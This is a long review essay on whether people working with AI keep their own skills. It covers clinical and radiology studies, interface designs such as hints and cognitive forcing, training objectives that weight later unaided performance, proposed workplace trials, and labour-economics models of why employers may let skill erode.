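In all three medical studies, AI helped the doctors, but they still scored below the AI alone. In the GPT-4 trial, the difference between doctors using the AI and the AI alone could be due to chance. *AI Consilium (2026)* cites two earlier randomised trials in which doctors with GPT-4 also failed to clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Better models have appeared since these studies, so the gap is probably wider now, unless doctors have also become better at using AI.

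The online workers did slightly better than the AI, but mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. They showed no clear improvement on questions where its suggestions were wrong. Xu and colleagues also tried choosing between the AI's answer and people's unaided answer based on how confident each was. This method scored 69.3% on a much larger set of questions, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was about as high for its mistakes as for its correct answers. Experts would presumably have caught more of the AI's mistakes than online workers did.

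*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety (2026)* found more room for human judgment to improve the result. On questions about AI safety, groups of three people scored 62.5% and an AI scored 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored about 77%, though the methods the researchers tried for choosing between the answers added little.

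If a person and an AI both overestimate the chance of a recession, averaging their forecasts does not remove the error. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty (2026)* derives how their errors must be related for a combined forecast to be more accurate than either alone. Current models did not meet this requirement on real forecasting questions, and prompting them to make different errors helped little.

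### How adding a person can lower quality

In the dermatology study, either the doctor's first answer or the AI's was right in 94% of decisions, so doctors who always chose correctly between the two would have easily beaten the AI. But doctors switched to the AI's answer only 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own only 65% of the time when the reverse was true.

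Showing the AI's sources did not solve this. Doctors adopted a correct answer from the AI 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they did not. But when the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer only 8 times out of 23 if a source seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 out of 25 if none did.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged the readings against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their own estimates towards them, but their average accuracy did not improve.

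The average concealed gains and losses. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists revised the odds of disease:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(odds before)

Both numbers would be 1 for someone who weighed everything correctly, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. That mistake alone would only waste some of the AI's help. The harm came because they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

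Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI has detected the same shadow, and its prediction alone would multiply the odds by four. She has already counted the shadow, so she should stay at 20%. If she treated the prediction as independent evidence and gave it full weight, she would go to 50%. Under the formula she goes to about 30%, so she discounts the AI heavily but still raises her estimate when she should leave it unchanged.

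An AI's analysis can also lose its independence. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. When an AI is influenced in this way, its agreement with the doctor is weaker evidence than it seems.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually send each case either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. If missed diagnoses are harmful enough, radiologists should take part in about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. Showing it to them would make sense far more often if they could learn to combine it correctly with their own evidence.

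They may not learn this from experience. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2022), in *Is your machine better than you?*, built a mathematical model of a doctor who supervises a machine that advises on biopsies. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she does the biopsy. If she doubts its recommendation to do one and sends the patient home, she gets no evidence that could settle her doubt. She may keep overruling the machine now and then forever, or wrongly conclude that it is better than she is.

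*ESMT Berlin's Machines can make better decisions than humans* concludes that people can keep overriding a machine without inherently distrusting machines. In practice, a missed cancer is often discovered later, so the paper's model fits best where feedback is slow or never reaches the person who made the decision. A hospital could gather some of the missing evidence by following up patients whom doctors sent home against the machine's advice.

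### What people still add

People sometimes know facts that the system lacks. In the radiology experiment, access to the clinical history brought readings 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. The AI did not have the history because privacy rules and logistics made such records hard to obtain for training. The GPT-4 system received histories, examination findings and test results, and did at least as well as the doctors. The human advantage will therefore shrink wherever somebody records such facts and gives the software access to them. It will last longer for things that only a person in the room notices, such as a patient's seeming more confused than yesterday. Even then, a nurse might only have to report the change and leave the diagnosis to the AI.

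Human judgment has a less secure advantage in unusual cases than people often assume. A disease that a surgeon sees once in a career may appear many times in the text an AI model was trained on. Three of the four models that Li and colleagues tested diagnosed 90% of 40 rare diseases, while senior doctors diagnosed 59% without help. The test somewhat favoured the AI, because the doctors could not look anything up and the cases were tidy written summaries.

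Human judgment is more likely to improve the result on problems that nobody has described before. Margondai and colleagues list solving such problems among people's remaining strengths, along with knowing when they are wrong. Part of their evidence is that leading AI systems scored under 5% on a set of unfamiliar puzzles in 2025. They also note that such advantages have been shrinking from one benchmark to the next, so an employer should not plan a decade of training around them.

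Better predictions do not settle conflicts between aims. A radiologist has to weigh a missed disease against a false alarm that sends a healthy person for more tests. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed disease, and no X-ray can show whether that is right. Xu and colleagues likewise think that people must help judge whether an AI's behaviour matches human intentions, especially in unfamiliar situations. The need for this kind of human judgment should last, but radiologists do not have to make the trade-off for each patient. A hospital could consult patients, decide once how much weight to give each error, and let software apply that decision.

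Somebody also has to take responsibility. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, report that AI now generates about three-quarters of Google's new code and that engineers approve it. They write that a person "reviews it and answers for it". Better models will not remove this role, because law and custom determine who answers for a mistake, though lawmakers could make the company answer instead. But responsibility does not automatically improve the work. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference to their results. The threat of a lawsuit might motivate people more, but it would not help an engineer catch errors in code she cannot understand.

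### Deciding and being able to decide

Whether a person should make a decision is a separate question from whether they should be able to make it. The evidence counts against having the person decide when the AI does better alone and the person has neither facts the AI lacks nor authority over the aims. In such cases, a doctor who insists on making the final decision will, on average, leave patients worse off.

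None of this refutes the second claim. People who can do the job are still useful when the AI fails, and for checking whether it is still better than they are. Agarwal and colleagues were able to show that the AI beat most radiologists only because five specialists could read the X-rays themselves.

Singh and colleagues model the output lost by preserving this ability where AI already does better work. They distinguish an AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). If workers cannot change employers, giving them more of the work lowers output today, and the only benefit is the skill they have when the AI fails. Greater capability increases the output lost while workers practice, because they fall further short of the AI, and greater reliability means that the firm needs their skill less often.

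Suppose an AI gets 95% of tasks right, a practised worker 80% and an unpractised one 50%, and the AI is down for 2% of tasks. If the worker does a tenth of the remaining tasks by hand to stay in practice, the firm loses about 1.5 correct results per 100 tasks and gains back only 0.6 from her better performance during outages. Practice is therefore not worthwhile unless a mistake during an outage does at least two and a half times as much harm as usual, which could easily be true in a hospital but probably not in an online shop.

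The example also assumes that doing a tenth of the work is enough practice. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) presents a model in which skill settles at a worker's full potential multiplied by the share of work done without AI, so a tenth of the practice would preserve only a tenth of the skill. If that were true, people would have to keep making most of the decisions to stay able to make them. But Caosun and Aral assumed this relationship rather than measuring it. The airline pilots' hand-flying held up better than their ability to keep track of the flight, so the amount of practice people need probably depends on the skill.

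Dividing cases between radiologists and the AI would give radiologists some of this practice without worsening results. With the 2019 AI, and if missed diagnoses were given enough weight, they would read many X-rays unaided because that gave the best results. A better AI would presumably leave them fewer such cases, and the hospital would then have to give up some accuracy to keep them in practice.

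## How an assistant could be designed, trained and tested to preserve skill

A hospital that switches off its AI to keep doctors in practice loses some accuracy each time. It would lose less if the doctors could practise while the AI was on. Whether they can depends on what help the AI gives and when. Engineers influence this through the interface and the model's training, and employers influence it through rules for the AI's use.

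### Thinking before seeing the answer

An assistant can ask for the worker's own answer before it shows the AI's. Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing because it makes people think when they make a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly for 75% of meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, depending on the version, had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

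When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups identified the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy. Across all the meals, the forcing groups scored 57% and those who saw the suggestion immediately scored 56%. Forcing therefore probably made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, perhaps because they ignored some good suggestions.

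Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each case would add half an hour to the day of someone who handles 60 cases. It is unpopular too, because people generally dislike mental effort, according to an analysis of more than 100 studies cited in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. The workers Ranjit and colleagues surveyed wanted straightforward, practical AI tools and often described developers' design choices as needless friction.

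The meal experiment measured whether people caught the AI's mistakes, but not their skill afterwards. A nurse who has to write down her own assessment before seeing an alert gets some practice at assessing patients, so this kind of requirement might also preserve skill. But a tired nurse could type anything to make the alert appear.

### Hints and feedback

Giving hints before answers has better evidence behind it, including Bastani and colleagues' test of a mathematics tutor. But withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and leave beginners stuck, and people find ways around the restriction. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a semester-long trial with 329 students. AI feedback that told students what to change nearly tripled the odds that they revised their work, compared with prompts that only asked them to reflect, and a mixture of the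 two worked best. Revising an essay doesn't necessarily teach someone to write, but a beginner who does nothing with a hint is unlikely to learn from it.

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people used an assistant without restricting it. In August 2026 they had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then solve six new ones without AI. One group practised without AI, and the others practised with an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the whole answer only if asked.

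Two of the groups with AI received feedback after each practice problem. It described how they had just used the assistant, explained what that meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding next time. It did not tell them to use the assistant less. Two groups, one of which also received the feedback, earned points according to how much of each problem they solved themselves. A correct answer earned ten points if they had used no AI or only its guidance, five if the assistant had supplied an intermediate result, and one if it had supplied the whole answer. The points had no cash value.

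| Group | Took the whole answer | Correct in practice | Correct later without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone took the whole answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). It also increased the odds that they solved each test problem unaided, by about half (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). Maier and colleagues had predicted both effects and used one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. Both results were statistically significant on these tests, but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on two-sided tests.

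The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. They made people use the assistant less, but whole answers still made up a large share of requests. Feedback hardly changed how many people ever took a whole answer, but after taking one, people took the next one too in 56% of cases with feedback, compared with 70% without. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which tested people on logic puzzles before and after they had access to AI, similarly found that improvement depended less on how often people asked for help than on whether they kept reasoning for themselves.

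Feedback seems to have required little extra effort. People who received it reported less mental effort than people in the points group, and did at least as well during practice as those with AI alone. But they were doing ten problems for a study. Someone who drafts 40 letters a day might soon stop reading feedback on each one, and a weekly summary might work better.

The experiment tested people on fractions immediately after a short session, so it cannot show that the benefit would last or extend to tasks such as drafting contracts or diagnosing faults. People who received feedback also did only about as well on the test as people who had practised without AI. The assistant without feedback did no clear harm, perhaps because it gave whole answers only on request and most people never asked for one.

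Building an assistant that improves skill more than practice without AI is hard but seems possible. Fan cites a supervised trial with 211 students in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who asked the assistant to explain concepts. In another trial, 968 adults improved by almost one standard deviation after practising empathetic communication with an AI that judged their attempts and guided them. A hospital could use AI this way to prepare nurses for difficult conversations. The practice would take time away from patients, but the nurses would do all of the talking themselves.

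### Rules about when to use AI

An employer can also set rules for when people use the software, without changing its design. Singh and colleagues list several, including settings without AI, a minimum number of cases a person must handle before getting access, and staged access. The energy company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

These rules suit different workers. A monthly session without the detector might maintain an endoscopist's skill, but a beginner has none to maintain and needs to handle cases alone before getting the tool. The rules also differ in how much time they take and when. If an insurer makes each new claims handler settle 200 claims without AI, and each claim takes ten extra minutes, the rule adds about 33 hours, once. A rule that adds two minutes to each of the handler's next 5,000 claims adds about 167 hours over that period.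 The first rule takes less time, but it does nothing to stop the skill from fading later.

The case for these rules rests mostly on evidence of what people lose without practice. Few employers have published comparisons of similar teams with and without such a rule, so nobody can say with much confidence whether 200 claims would be too few or far too many.

### What a training objective rewards

If a developer trained an assistant to finish tasks, rules and prompts have to counteract that training. While building their assistant, Maier and colleagues noticed that the underlying model tended to give complete answers nobody had asked for. Developers commonly improve a model by having it produce replies, scoring them, and adjusting it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score might depend on whether a program passes its tests or whether the user liked the reply. Both are known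 within minutes, long before anyone can find out whether the user could write the next program alone. Two replies that solve the problem equally well therefore get the same score, even if only one taught the user something.

User approval does not fix this, because people are poor judges of their own learning. *To Trust or to Think* cites a study in which students preferred easy, passive instruction and thought they learned more from it, although tests showed that they learned more from more demanding instruction. The students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot also did not realise that their exam results had suffered.

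A developer who cared about later skill could add it to the score:

score = output now + w × later unaided performance

The weight w is how much a point of later skill is worth compared with a point of output today. Suppose an accounting firm is choosing between two versions of an assistant for its trainees, one that always answers and one that always hints. With answers, trainees get 95% of today's work right and would later get 50% right alone. With hints, they get 80% right today and would later get 62% right alone.

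| Version | Correct now | Correct later, alone | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 95 | 50 | 95 | 145 | 195 |
| Hints | 80 | 62 | 80 | 142 | 204 |

With hints, the trainee loses 15 points now and gains 12 later, so hints are better than answers only if w, the weight on later points, is above 1.25. An experienced accountant might lose five points now with hints and gain only one later, so w would have to exceed 5. If w is 2, an assistant that could estimate these numbers would give hints to the trainee and answers to the experienced accountant.

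The choice of the weight w depends on why someone wants to preserve the skill, so whoever sets w also settles much of the argument about whether skill matters. A firm that needs the skill only for outages would set w low if outages are rare and mistakes do little harm. Someone who values skill for the worker's own sake would set it higher, and might keep it there even if the AI never failed.

### Attempts to train for later skill

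Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used almost the same objective. Their participants chose exercises for fictional characters. The first 142 people received a random mix of four kinds of help: a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or nothing. An algorithm then learned from the records which kind to give in which situation. It maximised

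(1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without AI

which ranks the options as the earlier formula does if w = λ/(1 − λ). The researchers trained one version with λ at 0, for accuracy alone, and another with λ at 1, for learning alone.

Two experiments, with 316 and 964 new people, then tested the results. Training for accuracy worked. In the first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking got 75% of questions right with the version trained for accuracy, while the simulated AI alone got 71%. Training for learning mostly failed. People learned more from the version trained for learning than from the accuracy version only if they disliked effortful thinking, and only in the first experiment. Even for that group, the learning version did no better than showing everyone a recommendation and an explanation.

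Buçinca and colleagues suggest two reasons. The signal was weak because each person answered only six questions afterwards, and none of the four kinds of help the algorithm could choose from reliably taught people anything. A higher λ can make an assistant choose the best teaching method it has, but doesn't make that method effective.

They also found that people who saw an explanation alone were more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong. Yet the version that relied most on such explanations was the one that helped people learn. A design that reduces automation bias may therefore not build the most skill, so developers should test for both.

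Other attempts come from systems that share the controls of a vehicle with a person. Bragg and Brunskill (2020), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, proposed "learning-compatible performance support", help that lets people do well now and also learn the task or stay in practice. Their algorithm estimates how much worse the learner's next action is than an expert's. If the gap is large enough, the algorithm may step in, and it is more likely to do so as the gap grows. The learner can therefore make small mistakes and see what follows. The method improved learning in several tasks, including a complex flight-control task.

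In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) steered learners towards situations that would teach them something. They found these by comparing how well a learner would do from a given position with and without help. If the difference is small, the situation is probably too easy or too hard. Their software scored each possible path by adding its average "learnability" to the usual reward for doing the task well, weighting the two equally. It also gave the learner more control where learnability was high.

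Sixty people took part in a driving-simulator test of the new method, 30 on a racetrack and 30 parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with the new method, ten with ordinary shared control (in which the computer supplied 80% of the steering and pedal inputs) and ten alone. Everyone drove unaided before and after practising. Lap times on the racetrack improved about five times as much with the new method as with ordinary shared control, and parking from an unfamiliar angle improved more than seven times as much. People who used the new method also had roughly half as many collisions while practising as people who practised alone.

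Ratios like these can look impressive when the comparison group barely improved, and the groups were tiny. People who practised alone cut their lap times the most, though those using the new method drove more smoothly and more like an expert. The whole experiment took about an hour, which is too short to show much about lasting skill. The measure of learnability also has a weakness. A large difference between aided and unaided driving at a bend shows that help works there, but a learner might get round it safely because the computer did most of the steering, and learn nothing.

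Srivastava and colleagues suggest extending the idea to programming, where an assistant could supply a word, a line or a whole function. In related work, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to complete the predictable parts of a program and leave the consequential choices to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, most preferred it to a standard assistant, and it made fewer suggestions. This is encouraging for discretion, because the programmer keeps the decisions that matter most. But "empower" here refers to what people can achieve with the assistant running, so a programmer could do very well by that measure and still be unable to work without it.

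### What developers say about reliance

Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on how to stop people relying too much on generative AI. The methods that helped include explanations designed to help people check the answer, statements of uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but ...") and having the AI criticise its own answer. These methods help people notice wrong answers, but they do much less to preserve the skill of someone who accepts a correct answer every time and so never practises.

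Developers' guidance for their own models comes closer to the question of skill. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to avoid encouraging reliance that is not in a person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code rather than a lesson in writing it, but it treats the case differently when people have said they want to improve their own abilities. The distinction is sensible, but a trainee in a hurry may never mention wanting to improve, and an assistant may not know that she is a trainee.

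OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, included an example in which a developer had set up the model as a mathematics tutor that gives hints. When a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model keeps guiding the student in the preferred reply, because the developer's instructions take priority over the user's. An employer who builds a tool on such a model could therefore make it teach, but could also make it give answers to a worker who would rather learn.

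Developers also offer learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which use guiding questions. As of mid-2026, Fan had found no public evaluation of whether any of them improves learning. Users have to turn these modes on, and workers have little reason to do so when a deadline is close.

### Testing the model, the pair and the person

Most benchmarks measure what a model can do alone. An employer may learn from a high score that an assistant writes good code, but not whether its users will still be able to. Others measure how a model treats its users. HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues released in 2025, scores assistants on six kinds of behaviour, including encouraging learning. It uses AI to simulate the users' messages and mark the replies. This makes it practical to repeat the test for every new model, and the results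 can show if an assistant never offers to teach. But no person takes part, so a reply can score well because it sounds instructive, even if nobody would learn from it.

Testing a person and an AI together measures the performance an employer gets while the tool is running. Measuring how much skill the person has kept requires a later test without the tool, like the mathematics students' exam.

Data on everyday AI use rarely include such a test. Fan calls this omission the "stock–formation gap", where stock is the expertise people already have and formation is the process of acquiring more. Anthropic has published data from more than four million conversations, but they describe tasks and outputs, not whether a user could later do the task alone. They also mostly reflect skilled work. Occupations that usually require a degree had an average AI exposure of 12–13% in these data, compared with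 under 1% for those that need little preparation. Experiments do measure learning, but those Fan reviewed typically involved between a few dozen and about a thousand people, most of them students or other beginners.

The same person can be an expert at one task and a novice at another. A programmer with 20 years' experience uses existing expertise when she fixes a familiar system and forms new expertise when she learns an unfamiliar library. An employer would have to test her on each separately.

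### A workplace trial

Fan proposes randomly assigning students to an assistant that gives answers, hints, feedback on their attempts or an assessment of them, and then testing them without AI on familiar and new problems, immediately and after a delay. An employer could adapt this design. For example, a large insurer that plans to give its claims handlers an assistant could randomly assign some to a version that drafts the decision, some to a version that asks for their view and then comments on it, and some to wait six months for any assistant. Those who wait would be the control group, and the insurer would only have to delay their access.

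Everyone would take a supervised test without AI at the start, after three months and after six months. The cases should be new and of a kind the handlers had not seen for several weeks, so that they could not just remember an answer. Markers should not know which group a handler was in. Unlike the trial with patent lawyers, the test should cover both drafting and reviewing. In one part, handlers would make a decision from scratch, and in another they would look for the errors in a file prepared by AI.

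The insurer would also record how many claims each group settled and how many decisions it later had to correct. If handlers who gave their view first settled 4% fewer claims but scored six points higher on the test, managers would know how much output they were giving up for the gain in skill. The insurer could also use logs of rejected advice to help assess whether discretion changed along with skill.

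The trial would need about 1,200 people, 400 in each of its three groups, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups under standard assumptions. It would need more if colleagues share tips or a manager, and Fan expects to need thousands of students for effects of that size. Smaller firms could pool their results. Researchers should also try to test everyone they assigned, including people who leave, because otherwise an assistant that causes the weakest handlers to quit might appear to teach best.

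Some workplaces could not ethically have a control group that works without AI. If a detector saves lives, a hospital should not withhold it for six months to study its doctors. The hospital could still compare two ways of using the detector and test the doctors on recorded examinations.

### How people could game the measure

Once a measure of workers' later skill affects a purchase or a bonus, people will have reasons to improve the score without improving the skill. A developer could train its assistant to drill users on the type of question in the test. An employer who wanted to show progress could lower the starting score by giving the first test at the end of a night shift. If the measure were the gap between people's work with and without AI, a developer could shrink the gap by making the AI worse. The test results should therefore include the scores with and without AI, not just the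 difference, and an outside body should write new cases for each test.

Workers could also use AI secretly on tests, so supervision matters. Fan describes an online learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. They did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered but better on unsupervised tests. An employer who saw only the unsupervised results would have concluded that learning was going well.

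A record of what each worker can do without AI would also help a manager choose whom to dismiss. Workers who feared this might cram for the test or refuse to take part. Fan proposes that test results be kept from anyone who grades or disciplines students, deleted after a set time, and never used for important decisions about individuals. In the cancer clinics that Ehsan and colleagues studied, managers had no access to the log of clinicians' decisions, and the hospital kept it separate from performance measures. An insurer could similarly give each claims handler her own score and give managers only the group averages.

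### Is it paternalistic?

An experienced lawyer who asks an assistant for a clause at six in the evening wants the clause. If the assistant replies with a question, it treats her as a student, and its developer is in effect claiming to know better than she does what is good for her. This objection should matter to anyone who wants workers to have more discretion, because choosing when to learn is part of deciding how to do one's work.

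The objection that this is paternalistic is much weaker when the skill protects someone else, because paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Airlines make pilots practise in simulators for the passengers' sake, and a hospital that makes endoscopists work without the detector once a month is protecting patients, even if the doctors find it inconvenient.

When preserving skill mainly benefits the worker, giving feedback is easier to defend than refusing to give the answer. The assistant in the fractions experiment gave a full answer to anyone who asked, and the feedback only told people what they were giving up. Since people often misjudge how much they are learning, that information can give them more control over the choice.

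In that experiment, however, the people who took whole answers most often tended to be the least confident in their ability and the least fond of effortful thinking, and they also did worse on the test. If a learning mode were optional, they might be the last to turn it on. A reasonable compromise would be to give trainees hints by default and let them get the full answer with one more click.

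## Whether employers would choose such tools unprompted

An accounting firm whose AI tool gives trainees hints instead of answers loses some output now, but its accountants are more skilled later. If the gain outweighs the loss, the firm should choose such a tool without being told to. The MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) argues that learning at work can raise employers' productivity as well as improve workers' careers. Employers also know about the risk of deskilling. In a Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues, about half of business leaders said they could already see it, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years.

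A firm can foresee that a tool will erode its workers' skills and still choose it. Sometimes that is a sensible trade, but sometimes the person choosing gets the benefit while someone else bears the loss.

### Losing skill on purpose

Caosun and Aral's model of how AI use erodes skill separates these cases. A worker's output at any moment is

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where u is how much of the work goes through the AI, from 0 to 1, and S is the worker's skill. The part before the plus sign is what the worker produces without the AI. In the rest, α is what the AI adds whoever uses it, βS is what it adds in proportion to the user's skill, and γu allows for the AI being less useful on each further piece of work. Skill gradually approaches its maximum multiplied by (1 − u), at a speed set by κ.

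Suppose the maximum skill is 1, so that a fully skilled worker who never uses AI produces 1.00. With α, β and γ all equal to 1, the formula shrinks to S + u − u². If κ is 0.3, the best level of use is

u = ½ × (1 − 0.3/(δ + 0.3))

where δ is the discount rate, or how little the person choosing cares about the future. At a δ of 0.1, output ten years away counts for 37% as much as output today. At 0.3 it counts for only 5%. The fraction in the formula is the later output that a little more AI use destroys, as valued today, so it shrinks as the person choosing becomes less patient.

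| | No AI | Chosen at δ = 0.1 | Chosen at δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Output at first | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Years until output drops below 1.00 | – | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| All output, discounted at 0.1 | 10.00 | 10.16 | 10.00 |

A worker who chooses the middle column gets almost seven good years, followed by a permanent loss of less than 2%. She ends up less skilled and slightly less productive than she was, but nobody has wronged her, because she comes out ahead by her own standards and could have refused the AI.

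Now suppose her manager chooses, and he discounts the future at 0.3 because he expects a promotion. He doubles her use of AI. Output looks excellent while he is there, and most of the decline comes after he leaves. At her own discount rate, the doubling cancels her entire gain from AI, so she is exactly as well off as she would be without it. If he were slightly more impatient, the AI would leave her worse off. It would also do so if her skill had any value to her outside this job, such as helping her find another one. If each unit of skill were worth an extra 0.1 a year to her, the manager's choice would leave her about 0.19 worse off than she would be without AI. Caosun and Aral call this situation the augmentation trap.

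These calculations make the employer look better than they should in one respect, because they count output as the worker's gain. A claims handler on a fixed salary may get none of the early increase but still lose the skill. The loss is reversible in the model, however. If the worker stops using AI, half of the missing skill returns in about 2.3 years.

The trap can be worse where AI replaces skill more than it rewards it (β below 1 in the model). Beginners then gain most from the AI, use it most and learn least, which makes them rely on it even more. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, full skill is 5 and takes about a decade to build. Workers who start above roughly 1.67 reach full skill, while those who start below it eventually lose all their skill. An impatient manager raises that threshold, so a junior worker could lose all her skill under the manager's choices even if she would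 have become an expert under her own.

The better the AI, the less reason the firm itself has to worry about lost skill. If α rises from 1 to 1.5 in the first example, a patient worker puts 37.5% of the work through the AI, and her skill falls to 0.625. But output settles at about 1.05, higher than it would have been without AI. With these values, output ends up below 1.00 only if α is between 0.75 and 1.25, when the tool is useful but not very good. Unless the tool failed, an employer with an excellent one could let skill decline and still get more output than before, so workers would have to object on grounds other than lost output.

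Nobody has tested the model's main prediction. Caosun and Aral suggest randomly giving some managers short-term bonuses and others bonuses based on several years' results, and checking whether the first group promotes AI use more and leaves its workers less able to work without it. The model also excludes any tool that builds skill, so it would not fit the customer-support agents who still worked faster when their AI assistant was unavailable.

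### Which workers would get the practice

A firm that decides to preserve some skill also has to decide which workers should keep it. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers cannot leave preserves skill only so that they can cover for the AI when it fails. It therefore gives the most practice to its weakest workers, who have the most to learn and whom it does not have to pay much more once they reach the level it needs. It lets the strongest workers' skills fade because they will still be able to cover an outage.

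The pattern can reverse when workers can leave. Singh and colleagues imagine two identical firms that pay the same wages, as firms with fixed salary bands might. Neither can outbid the other, so they compete by offering work that builds skill. Such work attracts strong workers most, because a gain in skill raises their pay more than it would raise a weaker worker's. Firms also lose less output by letting strong workers practice, since they are nearly as good as the AI. A software company might therefore leave interesting problems to its best engineers and have its juniors simply approve what the AI writes.

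In the model, a more capable AI strengthens this motive because workers have more to learn from it. That assumption is doubtful. Among the patent lawyers who worked with AI for three months, only the seniors got better at working without it, though they presumably had less to learn.

Competition for workers can also discourage firms from preserving skill. If workers give little weight to what a job will teach them, a firm that trains them gets few extra applicants and still loses some of the people it trained. Singh and colleagues give a numerical example in which one firm builds skill, while another builds none and hires from the same pool of workers. The firm that builds none earns 7.73 per worker, compared with 7.47 for the firm that builds skill. The example shows that free-riding can be more profitable, but not how often it is. The analysis is theoretical, and testing it would require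 matching records of how firms divide work between people and AI with records of who changes jobs.

### Skills that workers can take with them

Firms can free-ride on training that other firms pay for. Suppose an insurer could give a claims handler regular practice without AI at a cost of $5,000 in lost output, and that this would make her worth $8,000 a year more to any insurer. A rival would then offer her up to $8,000 more, and her employer would have to match the offer or lose her. Either way, it would never recover the $5,000. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Gary Becker (1962) concluded that firms in a competitive market will not pay for training that is equally useful elsewhere, and that workers instead pay for it by accepting lower wages while they learn. *Do Some Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?* describes this as a central proposition of the theory of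 on-the-job training.

Becker's argument alone does not imply that people get too little training. The handler gains $8,000 a year, so she should be glad to give up $5,000 for it. But she may get too little training if she can't afford the pay cut, if her employer's pay scale does not allow one, or if she does not realise that her skill is fading.

However, firms do pay for portable skills when the labour market is imperfect (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999, *Beyond Becker*). If rivals would offer the trained handler only $3,000 more, her employer can match that and keep the other $5,000 she adds each year, so the training pays for itself within a year. Rivals might offer less because they cannot tell how good she is. In Acemoglu and Pischke's *Why Do Firms Train?*, this ignorance can lead an economy to settle into a state where people rarely quit and firms train them well, or into one where people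 often quit and firms train them little.

Minimum wages and union pay scales can have a similar effect by narrowing the gap between skilled and unskilled pay. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* suggests that this may be why firms in Europe and Japan pay for more general training than American ones. Booth and Zoega later reported considerable evidence, in *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?*, that firms pay for such training, but showed that they might do so even without narrow pay gaps. Bhaskar and Holden (2003), in *Wage Differentiation via Subsidised General Training*, anticipated the idea that firms use training to attract better workers, and thought that firms might even provide too much of it.

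This explanation for why firms neglect skill has the longest record of evidence of any, though the evidence concerns ordinary training, not AI. The exception is also only partly good for workers. An employer will pay to preserve the handler's skill because it can pay her less than her work is worth. Caosun and Aral point out that she also has less reason to protect the skill herself if other firms won't pay much for it.

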